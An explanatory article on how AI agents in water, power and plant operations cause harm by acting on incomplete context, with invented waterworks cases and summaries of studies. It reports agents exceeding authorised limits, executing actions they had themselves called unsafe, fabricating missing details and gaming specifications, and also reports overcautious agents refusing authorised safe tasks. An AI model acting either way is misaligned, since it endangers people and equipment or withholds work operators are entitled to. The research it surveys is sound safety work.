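# Harms from AI systems acting on incomplete context in safety-critical operations

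## What does it mean for an AI system to act on incomplete context?

An AI system that helps run a water network, a power grid or a chemical plant can cause damage by issuing a command that fits the information it has but is wrong because of a fact it lacks. This can happen without an attacker or a harmful goal. Most documented cases come from computing operations, where the usual damage is lost data or a service outage. Fewer come from physical plants, where a wrong command can break machinery or injure people.

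### Operational technology and its layers

Operational technology (OT) refers to computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment, such as pumps, valves, breakers and turbines. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) distinguishes the process, which produces the output, from the controller, which keeps the process within its specification. A controller can work in open loop, where fixed settings determine the output, as with a pump on a timer. In closed loop, the output feeds back into the control, as when a pump's speed follows a pressure reading. In manual mode, people control the process entirely.

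OT differs from office computing mainly in what an error can affect, because a program in OT acts directly on the physical world. NIST lists danger to human life, damage to the environment and lost production among the possible consequences. People who secure OT typically put safety first, and rank the integrity and availability of the system above the confidentiality of its data.

Engineers commonly describe a plant's computers with the Purdue model, whose levels run from the equipment up to the company's business networks. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies, sorts established and potential uses of AI by these levels. The table follows that list and adds examples from a waterworks.

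| Level | What is there | At a waterworks | Uses of AI that CISA lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors and actuators | Pressure gauges, pumps, valves | Source of data for training predictive models |
| 1: local controllers | Small computers that regulate one process | The controller that switches a pump | Lightweight predictive models that detect anomalies, balance loads or hold a known safe state |
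| 2: local supervision | Systems that oversee a process, and their screens | The control-room display | Models that look for early signs of equipment trouble and alert operators |
| 3: site-wide supervision | Production management and archives of past readings | Years of pressure and flow data | Maintenance forecasts; recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Ordinary office IT | Work orders, purchasing, email | Language models and AI agents for business processes; joint analysis of OT and IT data |

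Machine learning is thus already used close to the equipment, mostly in predictive models that learn what normal operation looks like from past readings. In this picture, language models, which take in and produce ordinary text, are used at the business levels, where they typically work on data exported from the plant.

An AI agent is a system that uses an AI model to choose actions and carries them out through tools, with little or no human intervention at each step. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which the agent plans a step, acts through a tool, observes the result and starts again. Software around the model turns its output into commands and returns the results as new input. Rule-based automation has such loops too, as Reid and colleagues point out, and so do chess engines and self-driving cars. Agents built on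 language models differ in being general-purpose. The same agent can work from a pump's status, a written procedure and a weather warning.

That makes them attractive for lower-level control in the plant, and the division shown in the table is becoming less strict. Researchers have put language models in charge of pumps, though so far only in simulation. In *From Rule-based to Agentic* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026), language-model agents decide when to run seven drainage pumps in a model of a sewer system in eastern China. In *WaterAdmin* (2026), also a simulation study, language-model agents set targets such as pressure ranges and tank levels, and a separate machine-learning program operates the pumps and valves to meet them. A wrong target in that arrangement still affects the equipment, even though the language model doesn't control it directly.

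### Reporting, recommending and acting

An AI system's potential to do harm depends more on its role than on the level at which it operates. At any level, it can report what is happening, recommend what to do, or act.

A system that reports leaves both the judgement and the action to staff. ControlRooms sells one for chemical and energy plants, according to Chemical Online's *ControlRooms Unveils First Agentic Troubleshooting System For Chemical & Energy Operations*. One of its agents searches readings from thousands of instruments for anomalies before the conventional alarms go off. The automation company Emerson (2026) has announced agents that recommend actions, built into its control platform for power and water utilities. If a steam turbine's start-up stalls, an agent looks for the cause and proposes a correction, which goes ahead only if an operator approves it. Both descriptions come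 from vendors and don't show how well the products work.

Some AI systems also control physical equipment. At the Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, AI agents directly control acid gas removal, according to Control Global's *Aramco and Yokogawa commission autonomous-control, AI agents* (2025). These agents use reinforcement learning, a method of learning by trial and error, and are not language models. According to Hydrocarbon Engineering's *Aramco and Yokogawa announce major AI milestone*, the supplier, Yokogawa, first trained them on a simulator of the plant, then introduced them in three phases and connected them to the plant's existing control system to use its safety functions.

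One system can move through all three roles. In *AI-Driven Framework for Adaptive Water Network Management with Proof-of-Concept Implementation*, Fasha, Al-Maayta and colleagues (2026) plan a language-model agent for the water network of Amman, Jordan. It would start by issuing alerts, then make recommendations that need approval, and finally control the network autonomously under human oversight. They have tested the early part on a computer model of a district with 1,164 junctions. When they simulated a burst that leaked 30.1 litres per second, conventional code located it from changed flows in 15 pipes, and the language model wrote up the findings for staff. Its first recommendation was to isolate the affected zone immediately. In the planned final phase, an agent could carry out the same recommendation by sending a function call, isolate_zone(), to motorised valves. They have not built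 this phase, and their design keeps operator approval for critical functions.

The recommendation and the function call rest on the same data, but somebody reads the recommendation before anyone acts on it. That person may know that a crew is flushing a main in the zone, or that a hospital there has no other supply. CISA and its partners cite operators' ability to "provide context" as a benefit of keeping people in the decision. They also distinguish passive AI systems, whose recommendations can go through a plant's usual procedure for approving changes, from active ones, which influence control directly and can let a problem grow before operators notice it.

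Nextgov's *Regulatory Agency Issues First Document Addressing AI in Nuclear Operations* (2022) describes a draft in which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission used a finer scale, from Level 1, where human decision-making leads, to Level 4, where fully autonomous machines decide. On any such scale, a system's formal role can differ from its real one. For example, a system that formally only makes recommendations is in effect acting if operators accept every recommendation without checking it.

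### The pump example

The pump example, an invented case, shows how an action can be well founded and still be wrong. A waterworks supplies a town with one pump on duty and one on standby. An AI agent reads the pressure, the flow and the status of both pumps, and has the technical permission to start and stop them. One morning the pressure in the main falls, so the agent starts the standby pump. A maintenance crew had opened that pump the afternoon before, and the only record is a paper permit on a clipboard in the control room. Starting the pump can wreck it and injure anyone working on it.

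The agent knew that:

- the pressure had fallen below the limit in its instructions;
- the duty pump was already running at full output;
- the control system showed the standby pump as available;
- the written procedure for this situation was to start the standby pump.

It did not know that:

- the crew had opened the pump;
- a permit prohibited starting it;
- "available" meant only that the controller had received no fault signal, and not that anyone had looked at the pump.

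Starting the pump looked right on that information, because it followed the procedure and the readings supported it. Waiting was also risky, since low pressure in a water main is a hazard. The language model in the Amman trial listed junctions with very low pressure as a contamination risk. An experienced operator who had only the same screen would probably have started the pump too. But operators usually know more than the screen shows. They may have signed the permit, heard about the job when the shift changed, or seen the crew's van outside.

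The example assumes that nobody cut and locked the power supply before opening the machine. Crews in a well-run plant normally do this, and the agent's command would then have had no effect.

Simple automation can also act on incomplete context. In the sewer system that Tian and colleagues modelled, the existing control scheme starts a pump when the water in a storage tank reaches a set level and stops it when the water has dropped far enough. This rule does not account for open pumps either, but an engineer can read it and see that it depends on one measurement. Its blind spots are therefore easier to list than those of an agent that combines readings, documents and outside information. Because such an agent takes in so much, staff may assume that it has taken in the permit.

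More information does help. The agents in this simulation had flow and level readings from only 13 locations, along with rainfall records, but they also read official weather warnings and started pumping before the rain came. Over ten real rainfall events, they cut the combined volume of flooding and sewer overflow by 69.1 to 90.6 percent compared with the existing rules. Tian and colleagues also added a final check that each action comes at a suitable time and agrees with the operating knowledge on file. If an action fails, the system falls back on the existing rules. Neither the check nor the fallback would keep the open pump from starting, because the check cannot find a conflict with a permit that is not on file, and the existing rules would start the pump as soon as the water reached the set level.

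### Incomplete-context harm and its neighbours

Context means the facts about a situation that determine whether an action is right, including facts not recorded anywhere the system can read. Incomplete-context harm is damage from an action that looked right given the information the system used to choose it, but was wrong because of facts missing from that information.

The definition needs both conditions. Every controller, human or machine, works with incomplete information, but most of what is missing, such as the colour of the pump house in the agent's case, doesn't affect what the controller should do. A gap counts only if the missing fact would have changed the right action. If the action was already unreasonable given the information available, the failure wasn't due to the gap.

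*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025) describes the nearest established category, mistakes, in which an AI system causes harm without knowing that its outputs will lead to it. In the paper's example, which closely resembles the pump example, an agent running a power grid is unaware that a transmission line needs maintenance, overloads the line and causes an outage. The category is broader than acting on incomplete context, because a system can also fail to foresee harm when it reasons badly from complete information.

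Small changes to the pump example would make it a case of malfunction, misuse or misalignment instead. In a malfunction, part of the system fails to do its job. For example, a broken gauge might report normal pressure as low, or the agent might mean to start one pump but send the command to another. In the original case, the gauge, the network and the agent all worked as designed. Misuse is harm that a person intentionally uses an AI system to cause, as when an employee who knows about the open pump tells the agent to start it in order to injure a colleague. In a third variation, the permit is in the agent's data, but the agent starts the pump anyway because its training rewarded steady pressure above everything else. The agent is then pursuing a goal that its operators do not share. Shah and colleagues call this misalignment, which they distinguish by whether the system knew it was acting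 against its developer's intent.

Real cases will often fit more than one of these categories. Shah and colleagues say that their areas of risk overlap and do not cover everything, and they use "know" broadly enough to include a bias that a model has picked up in training. Language models also sometimes fabricate plausible facts. An agent without maintenance records might state that no work is in progress and then act on that statement, which is a malfunction that began with missing context. An attacker can also cause an agent to lack accurate context on purpose. NIST's list of incidents that an OT system may face includes false information that leads operators to take inappropriate action. An agent deceived in this way responds correctly to the information it has, but the case counts as misuse because a person intended the result.

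A missing fact is harder to tell apart from a wrong goal, because instructions also leave things out. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, from the Australian government's cyber security centre and five partner agencies, gives the example of an agent that is told to maximise a system's uptime and disables security updates because they require restarts. The agencies class this as specification gaming, where an agent meets the wording of a goal but defeats its purpose. It could equally be classed as missing context if nothing in the agent's information showed that the operators cared about updates. "Keep the pressure up" has the same weakness at the waterworks, because people don't think to add an exception for a pump under repair.

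Missing context can also include facts that the system could have looked up. Taps in Amman typically run on cycles of 24 to 48 hours, so a sudden loss of pressure may mean a burst pipe or a scheduled shutdown, and Fasha and colleagues require their agent to tell the two apart. An agent that mistakes a scheduled shutdown for a burst lacks context if the timetable exists only in an engineer's head. If the timetable is in a database that the agent could have searched but didn't, its context was still incomplete, but much of the fault lies in how the agent works.

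One practical way to sort such cases is to give the same system the missing fact and see whether it still takes the same action. An agent lacked context if it leaves the pump alone once it has the permit, but it has a different problem if it still starts the pump. One rerun is not always enough to tell. When Tian and colleagues replaced words in their agents' instructions with synonyms, the quality of control changed, and even the most consistent of the four language models they tested varied by 4.8 percent relative to its average.

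## Why does an AI system act when it lacks information it needs?

An engineer can rerun a case with the missing fact only after someone has identified it. Until then, the omission is hard to spot because the agent usually has plausible information in its place.

### How context goes missing

The table gives an invented example of each way in which a fact can fail to reach an agent.

| Why the fact is missing | The fact | What the agent has instead |
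|---|---|---|
| Nobody measures it | A crew left a buried valve half closed, and the valve has no position sensor | A network map that shows the valve open |
| The measurement is stale | A tank has been draining since its level gauge lost its radio link 40 minutes ago | The last level received, displayed as the current one |
| Only staff know it | Two pumps shake the pipework if they run together, so operators never run both | Two pumps marked "available" |
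| The agent has no access to it | The maintenance database lists a breaker as under repair | A control screen that shows the breaker as ready |
| A summary or handover drops it | The night shift wrote that a drain valve may open only once the tank is empty | A summary that says the drain valve may open |
| The agent has the wrong object | The controller called Station-7 runs live pumps, and Station-7T is the test unit | A note that staff can restart the test unit at any time |

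Wider access to the company's records would solve the breaker case, and it might solve the drain valve case if the agent could open the night shift's log. It wouldn't help with the buried valve or the shaking pipework, which aren't in any record.

An agent's own actions can also make its data stale. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026) point out in *Designing for Doubt* that after a command, the change may take time to appear, or the tool may return an unclear response. They discuss office software and servers, but the same can happen with a large valve that takes minutes to close. An agent that reads "open" while the valve is still closing might conclude that its command failed and close a second valve.

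When several agents share a job, information can be lost at each handover. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) lists this among the main ways groups of agents fail in business settings. It lists wrong assumptions about what another agent knows as a separate problem. At a waterworks, for example, a scheduling agent might rely on the maintenance agent to check for permits, while the maintenance agent only checks for faults.

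Summarising tools can lose facts even when there is only one agent. *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested web-research agents with a tool that read a page and passed on a summary of what was relevant to the goal. That saves space, but a similar tool summarising a shift log for an agent concerned with water pressure might leave out a line about a permit.

A mix-up between objects is harder to catch because the agent's records may all be accurate but describe the wrong object. In computing operations, an agent might mistake a live database for a test copy that staff can wipe at any time.

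### Why the system goes ahead

A language model receives a stretch of text, and if nobody put a permit into that text, there is no blank to show that it is missing, as there would be on a paper form. The gap is visible only if somebody made a place for the fact beforehand. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian give the example of a payroll tool that requires an employee number, an amount and a reason. If a manager asks the agent to give Sarah a bonus without stating the amount, ordinary code can detect the omission and block the request. The command to start a pump may require only the pump's number. If so, the agent's command in the pump example was complete, and a check for missing fields would not have blocked it.

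Instructions also leave out information, as "Keep the pressure up" does at the waterworks. In the payroll example, the manager may have only one Sarah in mind, while the staff list contains four. If the agent picks one, it makes a decision the manager never made.

When an agent guesses at one step, it also uses that guess in the next. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian warn that after a few steps an agent may be relying on a series of inferences, none of which it has checked against the actual state of the system. The agent typically doesn't record what it didn't know, so a supervisor who reads the log sees only a sequence of actions that look reasonable.

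Training probably explains part of an AI system's tendency to act without information it needs. Developers commonly ask people to rate a model's answers, then train the model to produce what the raters prefer. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian cite research by Sharma and colleagues, who found that models trained this way adapt their answers to the user's apparent preferences, even when this makes them wrong. Raters also tend to prefer confident answers to hedged ones. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian argue that the same reward teaches an agent to continue a task when it should stop, which they call compliance bias. However, the research they cite is about text, and they say the connection to agents' actions is underexamined.

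Scoring rules can make guessing the best strategy. Suppose that a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses *c* points and "I don't know" earns nothing. A guess with probability *p* of being right earns *p* − *c*(1 − *p*) on average, which is more than zero whenever *p* is greater than *c*/(1 + *c*). With no penalty for wrong answers, any guess with some chance of success is worth making, and with a 1-point penalty, a guess is worth making above 50 percent. If starting an open pump did 99 times as much harm as a prompt start does good, the threshold would be 99 percent. Waiting also does some harm in a plant, which lowers the threshold, but a model that developers have tuned on tests that don't penalize wrong answers is still likely to guess far too readily.

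Many tests of agents don't penalize guessing. According to Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, the benchmark AgentBench grades its database tasks only by whether the tables end up correct. An agent that guesses a record number correctly scores the same as one that looked it up. In WebArena, which tests agents on websites, extra checks count against a limit on steps. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian also cite Kapoor and colleagues, who observed that graders of web agents give a zero both to an agent that declines a task and to one that leaks the user's credit card. Companies that deploy agents often track completion rates and the number of turns per task, and an agent that asks questions looks worse on both.

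Some scoring now discourages guesses. The *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* of Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, describes an index that gives 10 percent of its weight to accuracy on a set of factual questions and 5 percent to avoiding wrong guesses on them.

### Blind goal-directedness

*Just Do It!?* (Shayegani, Hines and colleagues, 2025) tested how far computer-use agents, which operate a desktop computer with mouse and keyboard commands, will go with a task they should question. The researchers, from Microsoft, the University of California, Riverside, and Nvidia, define blind goal-directedness as a tendency to pursue goals "regardless of feasibility, safety, reliability, or context".

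The benchmark consists of 90 tasks on virtual desktops, 30 for each of three patterns. Nine models attempted the tasks, taking at most 15 steps on each. Another model read the record of every run and judged whether the agent had intended the undesired action and whether it had completed it. The researchers checked 48 of these runs by hand, and the judge agreed with them 93.75 percent of the time.

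| Pattern | Example | Intended | Carried out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring the context | Posting a file's text as a comment although the text is a threat | 81.1% | 52.5% |
| Making assumptions | Running "the script that organises files" when there are two scripts, and losing every file | 74.0% | 42.6% |
| Contradictory or impossible goals | Creating a 20,000-gigabyte partition on a 54-gigabyte disk | 87.4% | 28.9% |
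| All tasks | | 80.8% | 41.3% |

The tasks that invite assumptions are the closest examples of agents acting on incomplete context. Agents made up email addresses and transfer amounts that the instructions had left out, but they could often have found out more, for instance by opening both scripts before running one. In the task with the threatening comment, the agent failed to use a decisive fact that was already on the screen.

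These percentages don't show how often agents go wrong in ordinary use, because the researchers refined the tasks in pilot runs until the tasks reliably produced the behaviour. A run ended when the agent declared the task done, declared it failed or ran out of steps, and the set-up had no separate signal for asking the user a question. A control room differs in both respects, since most of its tasks are routine and an operator is usually available.

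Operators can't assume that an agent will avoid a risk just because it has written the risk down. In one run, OpenAI's o4-mini wrote that giving every user full access to some files was insecure and named a safer setting, but then typed the insecure command. In another, Claude Sonnet 4 described the oversized partition as unsafe and unrealistic, then went ahead because the user had asked for it.

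Instructing the agents to pause and reflect before each step helped to some extent. The share of tasks in which Claude Opus 4 intended the undesired action fell from 63.3 to 21.1 percent, and GPT-4.1's share fell from 84.4 to 44.4 percent.

### Noticing that something is missing

Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian ran seven models through 144 simulated scenarios from human resources and server administration. In 120 of these, the agent lacked a required detail, could not confirm the state of the system or had no approval for a major change. The other 24 supplied whatever had been missing, so the agent should simply have carried out the task. Without those 24, an agent that refused everything would have received a perfect score.

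Without special instructions, the models sometimes continued in hazardous scenarios and stopped in safe ones. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, stopped in 50.8 percent of the hazardous scenarios and completed 91.7 percent of the safe ones. Claude Opus 4.6 stopped in 61.7 percent of the hazardous scenarios but completed only 29.2 percent of the safe ones, although the user had authorised the action. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best in the hazardous scenarios but still failed to stop in one out of five.

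An instruction to pause when something was missing affected GPT-4o and GPT-5.4-mini very differently. With it, GPT-4o stopped in 83.3 percent of the hazardous scenarios, up from 53.3 percent, but its completion rate on the safe ones fell from 79.2 to 4.2 percent, or one scenario out of 24. GPT-5.4-mini improved on both measures. The exact percentages are rough because there were so few safe scenarios, but the drop for GPT-4o is too large to be due to chance.

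Both kinds of error can cause harm in a control room. An agent that asks again for an approval it already has can delay starting a pump while the pressure in a main is falling. These scenarios were easier than the pump example in one respect, because the researchers had defined in advance what each action required. An agent could treat the state of the standby pump as unconfirmed only if somebody had first decided that "available" on the screen doesn't count as confirmation.

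### Guessing at facts

Figures from autumn 2026 on guessing by AI models come from a test of factual recall, in which the models answer questions but don't operate anything. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced the test with 6,000 questions on 42 topics, and the current version has 3,000 questions. The subjects include law, health and software engineering.

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines a "hallucination rate" as the number of wrong answers divided by the number of all responses that weren't correct, including partial answers and questions the model didn't attempt. The rate therefore measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't give the right one. A rate of 59 percent doesn't mean that 59 percent of all the model's answers are wrong.

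At its maximum effort setting, GPT-6.2 Astra gave wrong answers to 59 percent of the questions it did not get right, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives October rates of 50 percent for Claude Opus 5.5, 11 percent for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4 percent for Gemini 4 Argon. Argon got about 48 of every 100 questions right. Of the other 52, it answered about 2 wrongly and gave a partial answer or none to about 50.

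In a control room, these rates matter when an operator asks a direct question, such as what a fault code on an old controller means. A model with a low rate is more likely to admit that it doesn't know. The rates are much less relevant to the pump example, because nobody asked the agent whether the pump was open, and no model could have learned the answer in training. An agent built on Argon might also have started the pump.

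### Confidence and success

Operators could use an agent's stated confidence to choose which actions to check if that confidence matched how often the agent succeeded. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it did on 100 difficult software tasks. One agent wrote each solution, and a second agent built on the same model estimated the probability that it was correct. The average estimate was 73 percent for GPT-5.2-Codex, which succeeded on 35 percent of the tasks. Gemini 3 Pro estimated 77 percent and succeeded on 22 percent, and Claude Opus 4.5 estimated 61 percent and succeeded on 27 percent. The gap may well be smaller on routine work, where agents succeed more often.

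The estimates hardly separated good work from bad. This was more serious than simple overconfidence, which would be easy to correct by lowering every estimate by the same amount. A common measure of this separation is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure. Chance gives 0.5, and the three models scored between 0.51 and 0.58 when they reviewed finished work.

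Agreement between models was also a poor guide to success. Before the work began, all three models made the same prediction of success or failure for 87 percent of the tasks, but only 13 percent of these shared predictions were right. If a plant uses one model to check another, their errors may not be independent. Reviewing agents gave at least a 70 percent chance of success to 72 percent of failed tasks when asked whether the solution was correct, but to only 45 percent when asked to look for bugs.

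On some tasks, a model's stated confidence becomes more useful at the end. Li and colleagues had five open-weight models answer difficult research questions, mostly by searching the web, and state their confidence at every step. At the last step, confidence separated right from wrong answers well, with an average AUROC of 0.85. Halfway through, neither stated confidence nor any other signal they tested exceeded 0.60. The researchers say this is partly because an agent's early confidence often concerned a line of search that it later abandoned.

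Li and colleagues recommend using an agent's final confidence to decide whether to start the task again. That works for web research, where a failed attempt wastes only time and money. An agent that operates equipment may take an irreversible step halfway through, when its confidence poorly predicts the outcome.

*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) compares three methods of getting a confidence estimate from an agent, and all three overestimated the actual success rate. The paper suggests that an agent that has already committed to an action tends to justify it. It recommends using such estimates to rank cases, and correcting them against real results before treating them as probabilities.

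Training can narrow the gap between an agent's confidence and its actual success. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) rewarded an agent for confidence that matched the eventual outcome of its task. In ALFWorld, a simulated household, the average gap fell from 0.42 to below 0.12, and the agent completed as many tasks as before. It learned to recognise from the first step which tasks it would fail, but had more trouble telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. To train an agent this way for a plant, engineers would need many recorded failures. They would probably have to generate these in a simulator, which would include only the surprises its designers thought of.

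Even perfect calibration doesn't make up for missing context. Suppose that starting the standby pump is the right action on 99 mornings out of 100. An agent that reports 99 percent confidence every morning, including the one when the pump is open, is perfectly calibrated.

### Do more capable models do better?

There is good evidence of improvement between some generations. Artificial Analysis (2026) found in September that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a hallucination rate of 92 percent on the earlier version of AA-Omniscience, and that GPT-6 Astra cut it to 51 percent without losing accuracy. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a test in which models faced difficult or impossible tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, went beyond its authorised target in 48 percent of cases, and GPT-6 Astra did so in none. This test is closer to operations than a quiz is, but it measures whether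 a model respects a stated limit, and the agent in the pump example had none.

The trend isn't steady, however. On the current version of AA-Omniscience, GPT-6 Astra's rate was 50 percent, and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra's was 59 percent. Mowshowitz (2026) gives a similar impression in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, where he finds the newer model able to solve extremely hard problems but poor at working out what the user wanted. This is commentary, not a controlled test.

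Knowing more and guessing less are also separate abilities. On the earlier version of the test, GPT-6 Astra answered 63 percent of the questions correctly and Gemini 4 Argon 50 percent, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), but Argon's hallucination rate was only 15 percent. (Artificial Analysis has since removed questions that had become too easy, so this figure isn't comparable with Argon's later 4 percent.)

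Claude Fable 5.2 is the most accurate model on the current version, answering 79 percent of questions correctly. Its net score, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, is 67, so it gave about 12 wrong answers per 100 questions. That is a hallucination rate of roughly 57 percent. It has far fewer gaps in its knowledge than Argon, but when it doesn't know an answer, it gives a wrong one more than half the time.

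In the experiments on blind goal-directedness, greater capability sometimes made the outcome worse. Llama 3.2 11B, a small model, intended the undesired action in 88.8 percent of tasks but carried it out in only 17.7 percent, because it often failed at the steps. DeepSeek-R1 intended it in 95.5 percent and carried it out in 57.7 percent. Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 were capable and more careful, and intended it in 63.3 and 65.5 percent. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

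A stronger model might also make better use of indirect signs. If it had access to a record of the maintenance crew's arrival at the waterworks, it could notice that the standby pump had been off since the crew arrived the previous afternoon, and ask the control room why.

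## How does one wrong action become physical damage?

An agent that asks the control room about the standby pump loses a minute or two. If it sends the start command instead, the motor may be turning before anyone can intervene, and cancelling the command doesn't undo an injury. Staff can often repair a mistaken change to a computer system by restoring a backup, but a command in a plant moves water, steam, electricity or machinery, and the movement can continue after the software reverses the command.

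### What the physical process adds

Another invented case at the waterworks shows how the damage builds up. A main 5 kilometres long and half a metre wide carries water to the town at 2 metres per second. Firefighters open several hydrants, and the agent, which has no information about the fire, mistakes the high flow for a burst pipe. It closes the valve at the town end of the main.

The water in the main weighs about 980 tonnes and has roughly the kinetic energy of a 1.5-tonne car at 180 kilometres per hour. If the valve shuts abruptly, that energy goes into compressing the water and stretching the pipe. Engineers estimate the rise in pressure as

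Δp = ρ × a × Δv

where ρ is the density of water, a is the speed at which a pressure wave travels along the main, and Δv is the change in the water's speed. With a density of 1,000 kilograms per cubic metre, a wave speed of about 1,000 metres per second and a change of 2 metres per second, the pressure rises by 2 million pascals, or 20 bar. Many water mains have a rated pressure of 10 or 16 bar, so this one could burst.

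The full pressure rise occurs only if the valve closes within the 10 seconds that the pressure wave takes here to travel to the far end of the main and back. Waterworks therefore usually fit large valves with slow drives, and a closure over several minutes would put little extra strain on the pipe. An agent that sends a function call such as isolate_zone() may have no information about the valve's drive.

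Delays between a command and its effect can lead an agent to overcorrect. Suppose that the agent also sets the chlorine dose and doesn't know that water takes 20 minutes to reach the gauge that measures chlorine. It finds a low reading and raises the dose by 20 percent. Instead of waiting for the increase to reach the gauge, it checks every five minutes, sees no change and raises the dose by another 20 percent each time. When the first increase reaches the gauge, the agent has already made four, and the dose is slightly more than double what it was.

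Damage can also spread because units depend on each other with little slack between them, which engineers call tight coupling. Two parallel power lines that each carry 60 percent of their capacity look safe. If an agent disconnects one, that line's current moves almost at once to the other, which then carries 120 percent of its capacity. The overloaded line may overheat and disconnect too, which pushes the load onto the next lines. By contrast, a large reservoir between two parts of a water network gives staff hours to correct a mistake.

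Reopening the valve at the waterworks doesn't repair the main. In the meantime, the firefighters have lost their supply, and low pressure can draw dirty water into the town's pipes through leaks. People are often too slow to prevent this kind of damage. The pressure wave reaches the far end of the main in 5 seconds, which is too little time for an operator to notice an alarm, work out the cause and choose a response. Contamination develops more slowly but is harder to notice. A laboratory typically needs about a day to grow bacteria from a water sample, so people drink the water before the results are ready.

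### Why stopping is not always safe

Stopping everything is a natural precaution when the situation is unclear, and it works for a conveyor belt in a parcel depot. The belt stops within a second or two of losing power, the parcels stay where they are, and the only consequence is a delay. Standing still is the belt's safe state, a condition staff can leave a process in without causing harm.

A nuclear reactor still needs cooling after operators shut it down. Control rods end the chain reaction within seconds, but radioactive material in the fuel continues to decay and give off heat. A reactor that produces 3,000 megawatts of heat at full power still produces about 180 megawatts (6 percent) immediately after shutdown, about 30 megawatts (1 percent) after an hour and about 15 megawatts (0.5 percent) after a day. Without cooling, the fuel can melt. An agent that responded to a suspected fault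 by shutting down every machine in the plant would also shut down the cooling pumps.

Many processes fall between these two. At the waterworks, stopping the pumps lowers the pressure, and an abrupt stop sends its own pressure wave along the main. Plants often leave hazardous shutdowns to a safety instrumented system, which is separate from the normal controls. Before engineers give an agent the rule "if in doubt, stop", they need to work out what stopping does to each process the agent can affect.

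### Right for the network, wrong for the process

A physical process can continue after the computer that controls it stops. If an intruder reaches the controller that fills a tank, an AI agent that monitors only the network might reboot the controller, which is a sensible way to remove the intruder. But the inlet valve stays open during the restart. If the tank has room for only 3,000 more litres and liquid is flowing in at 50 litres per second, it overflows after one minute. Spilled water may only wet the floor, but acid or fuel could injure people. A valve that closes by itself when it loses its signal would prevent the overflow, but the agent can't tell whether the plant has one.

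In *Learning Intrusion Response Strategies for OT Systems*, Le and Stadler (2026) trained an agent to make this type of decision in an emulated plant, where software stands in for three supervisory computers, two controllers and two water tanks. An attacker who already has access to the office network tries to take over a supervisory computer and use it to tamper with the tanks. Every 30 seconds, the agent can do nothing, reset one supervisory computer, reset one tank process, or reset all of them. A reset reboots the machine and changes its login details and network address, which removes the attacker's access but can interrupt operations.

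The agent can't observe the attacker directly. It receives six counts of packets, the small units in which data crosses a network:

- one count for traffic between the sections of the network;
- three counts for traffic between each supervisory computer and the office network;
- two counts for traffic between each tank's controller and the supervisory network.

These counts are hard to interpret because they also include ordinary work, such as routine commands to the controllers. The best version of the agent keeps 500 guesses about the state of the system, including how far the attack has progressed, and updates them with each new set of counts.

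Le and Stadler used reinforcement learning to train the agent in a simulation that penalized it for both damage and disruption. The agent loses 10 points per step for each tank the attacker has corrupted. It loses 3 points for resetting a tank process, 2 for resetting a supervisory computer, and 12 for resetting everything. With these penalties, resetting a tank process is worthwhile once the probability of tampering exceeds 30 percent, even if the agent looks only one step ahead.

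The agent was then tested on the emulated plant against three attackers. One took the shortest route to the tanks, one explored the network first, and one avoided machines the agent had recently reset. Against all three, the version with 500 guesses had lower costs than two versions that worked directly from recent packet counts, and came close to an idealised version that could see the attacker's progress.

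That success depends partly on prior knowledge of the attacker. Pogorelec (2026) points out in *Turn it off and on again, but for critical infrastructure* that the agent updates its guesses with a model that includes the attacker's behaviour. Le and Stadler didn't study whether their approach works on other networks or against other types of attack.

The agent has almost no information about the physical process. In its model, each tank is either working normally or corrupted by the attacker, so a nearly full tank and an empty one can have the same state, and resetting either carries a 3-point penalty. The agent gets no readings of level, flow or valve position, and can't tell whether anyone is working on the tank. In the model, actions also take effect immediately, which leaves out the minute in which the tank in the example overflows.

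Le and Stadler acknowledge that their model simplifies timing and leaves out operational safety. They plan to include safety constraints when they try the approach on an industrial testbed. But adding detail makes training harder. Recording whether each tank's level is low, normal or high would raise the number of possible states from 7,500 to 67,500.

Despite these gaps, an agent may sometimes be right to reset a live process. An attacker who controls a tank can make it overflow on purpose, and waiting may then be more dangerous than a reset. To choose, the agent would need to know the level in the tank.

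### The Boeing 737 MAX crashes

Software was acting on wrong information about physical situations long before anyone built agents on language models. NIST counts transportation systems as operational technology (OT), and official investigations have documented two such cases in detail in these systems, one in an airliner and the other in a robotaxi.

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines, which tended to push the nose up further when the aircraft was already flying nose-high. To counter this, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, describes how MCAS worked. The software monitored the angle of attack, which is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If the angle exceeded a threshold during manual flight with the flaps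 retracted, MCAS moved the stabiliser at the tail to push the nose down. The aircraft had an angle-of-attack sensor on each side, but MCAS used only one at a time.

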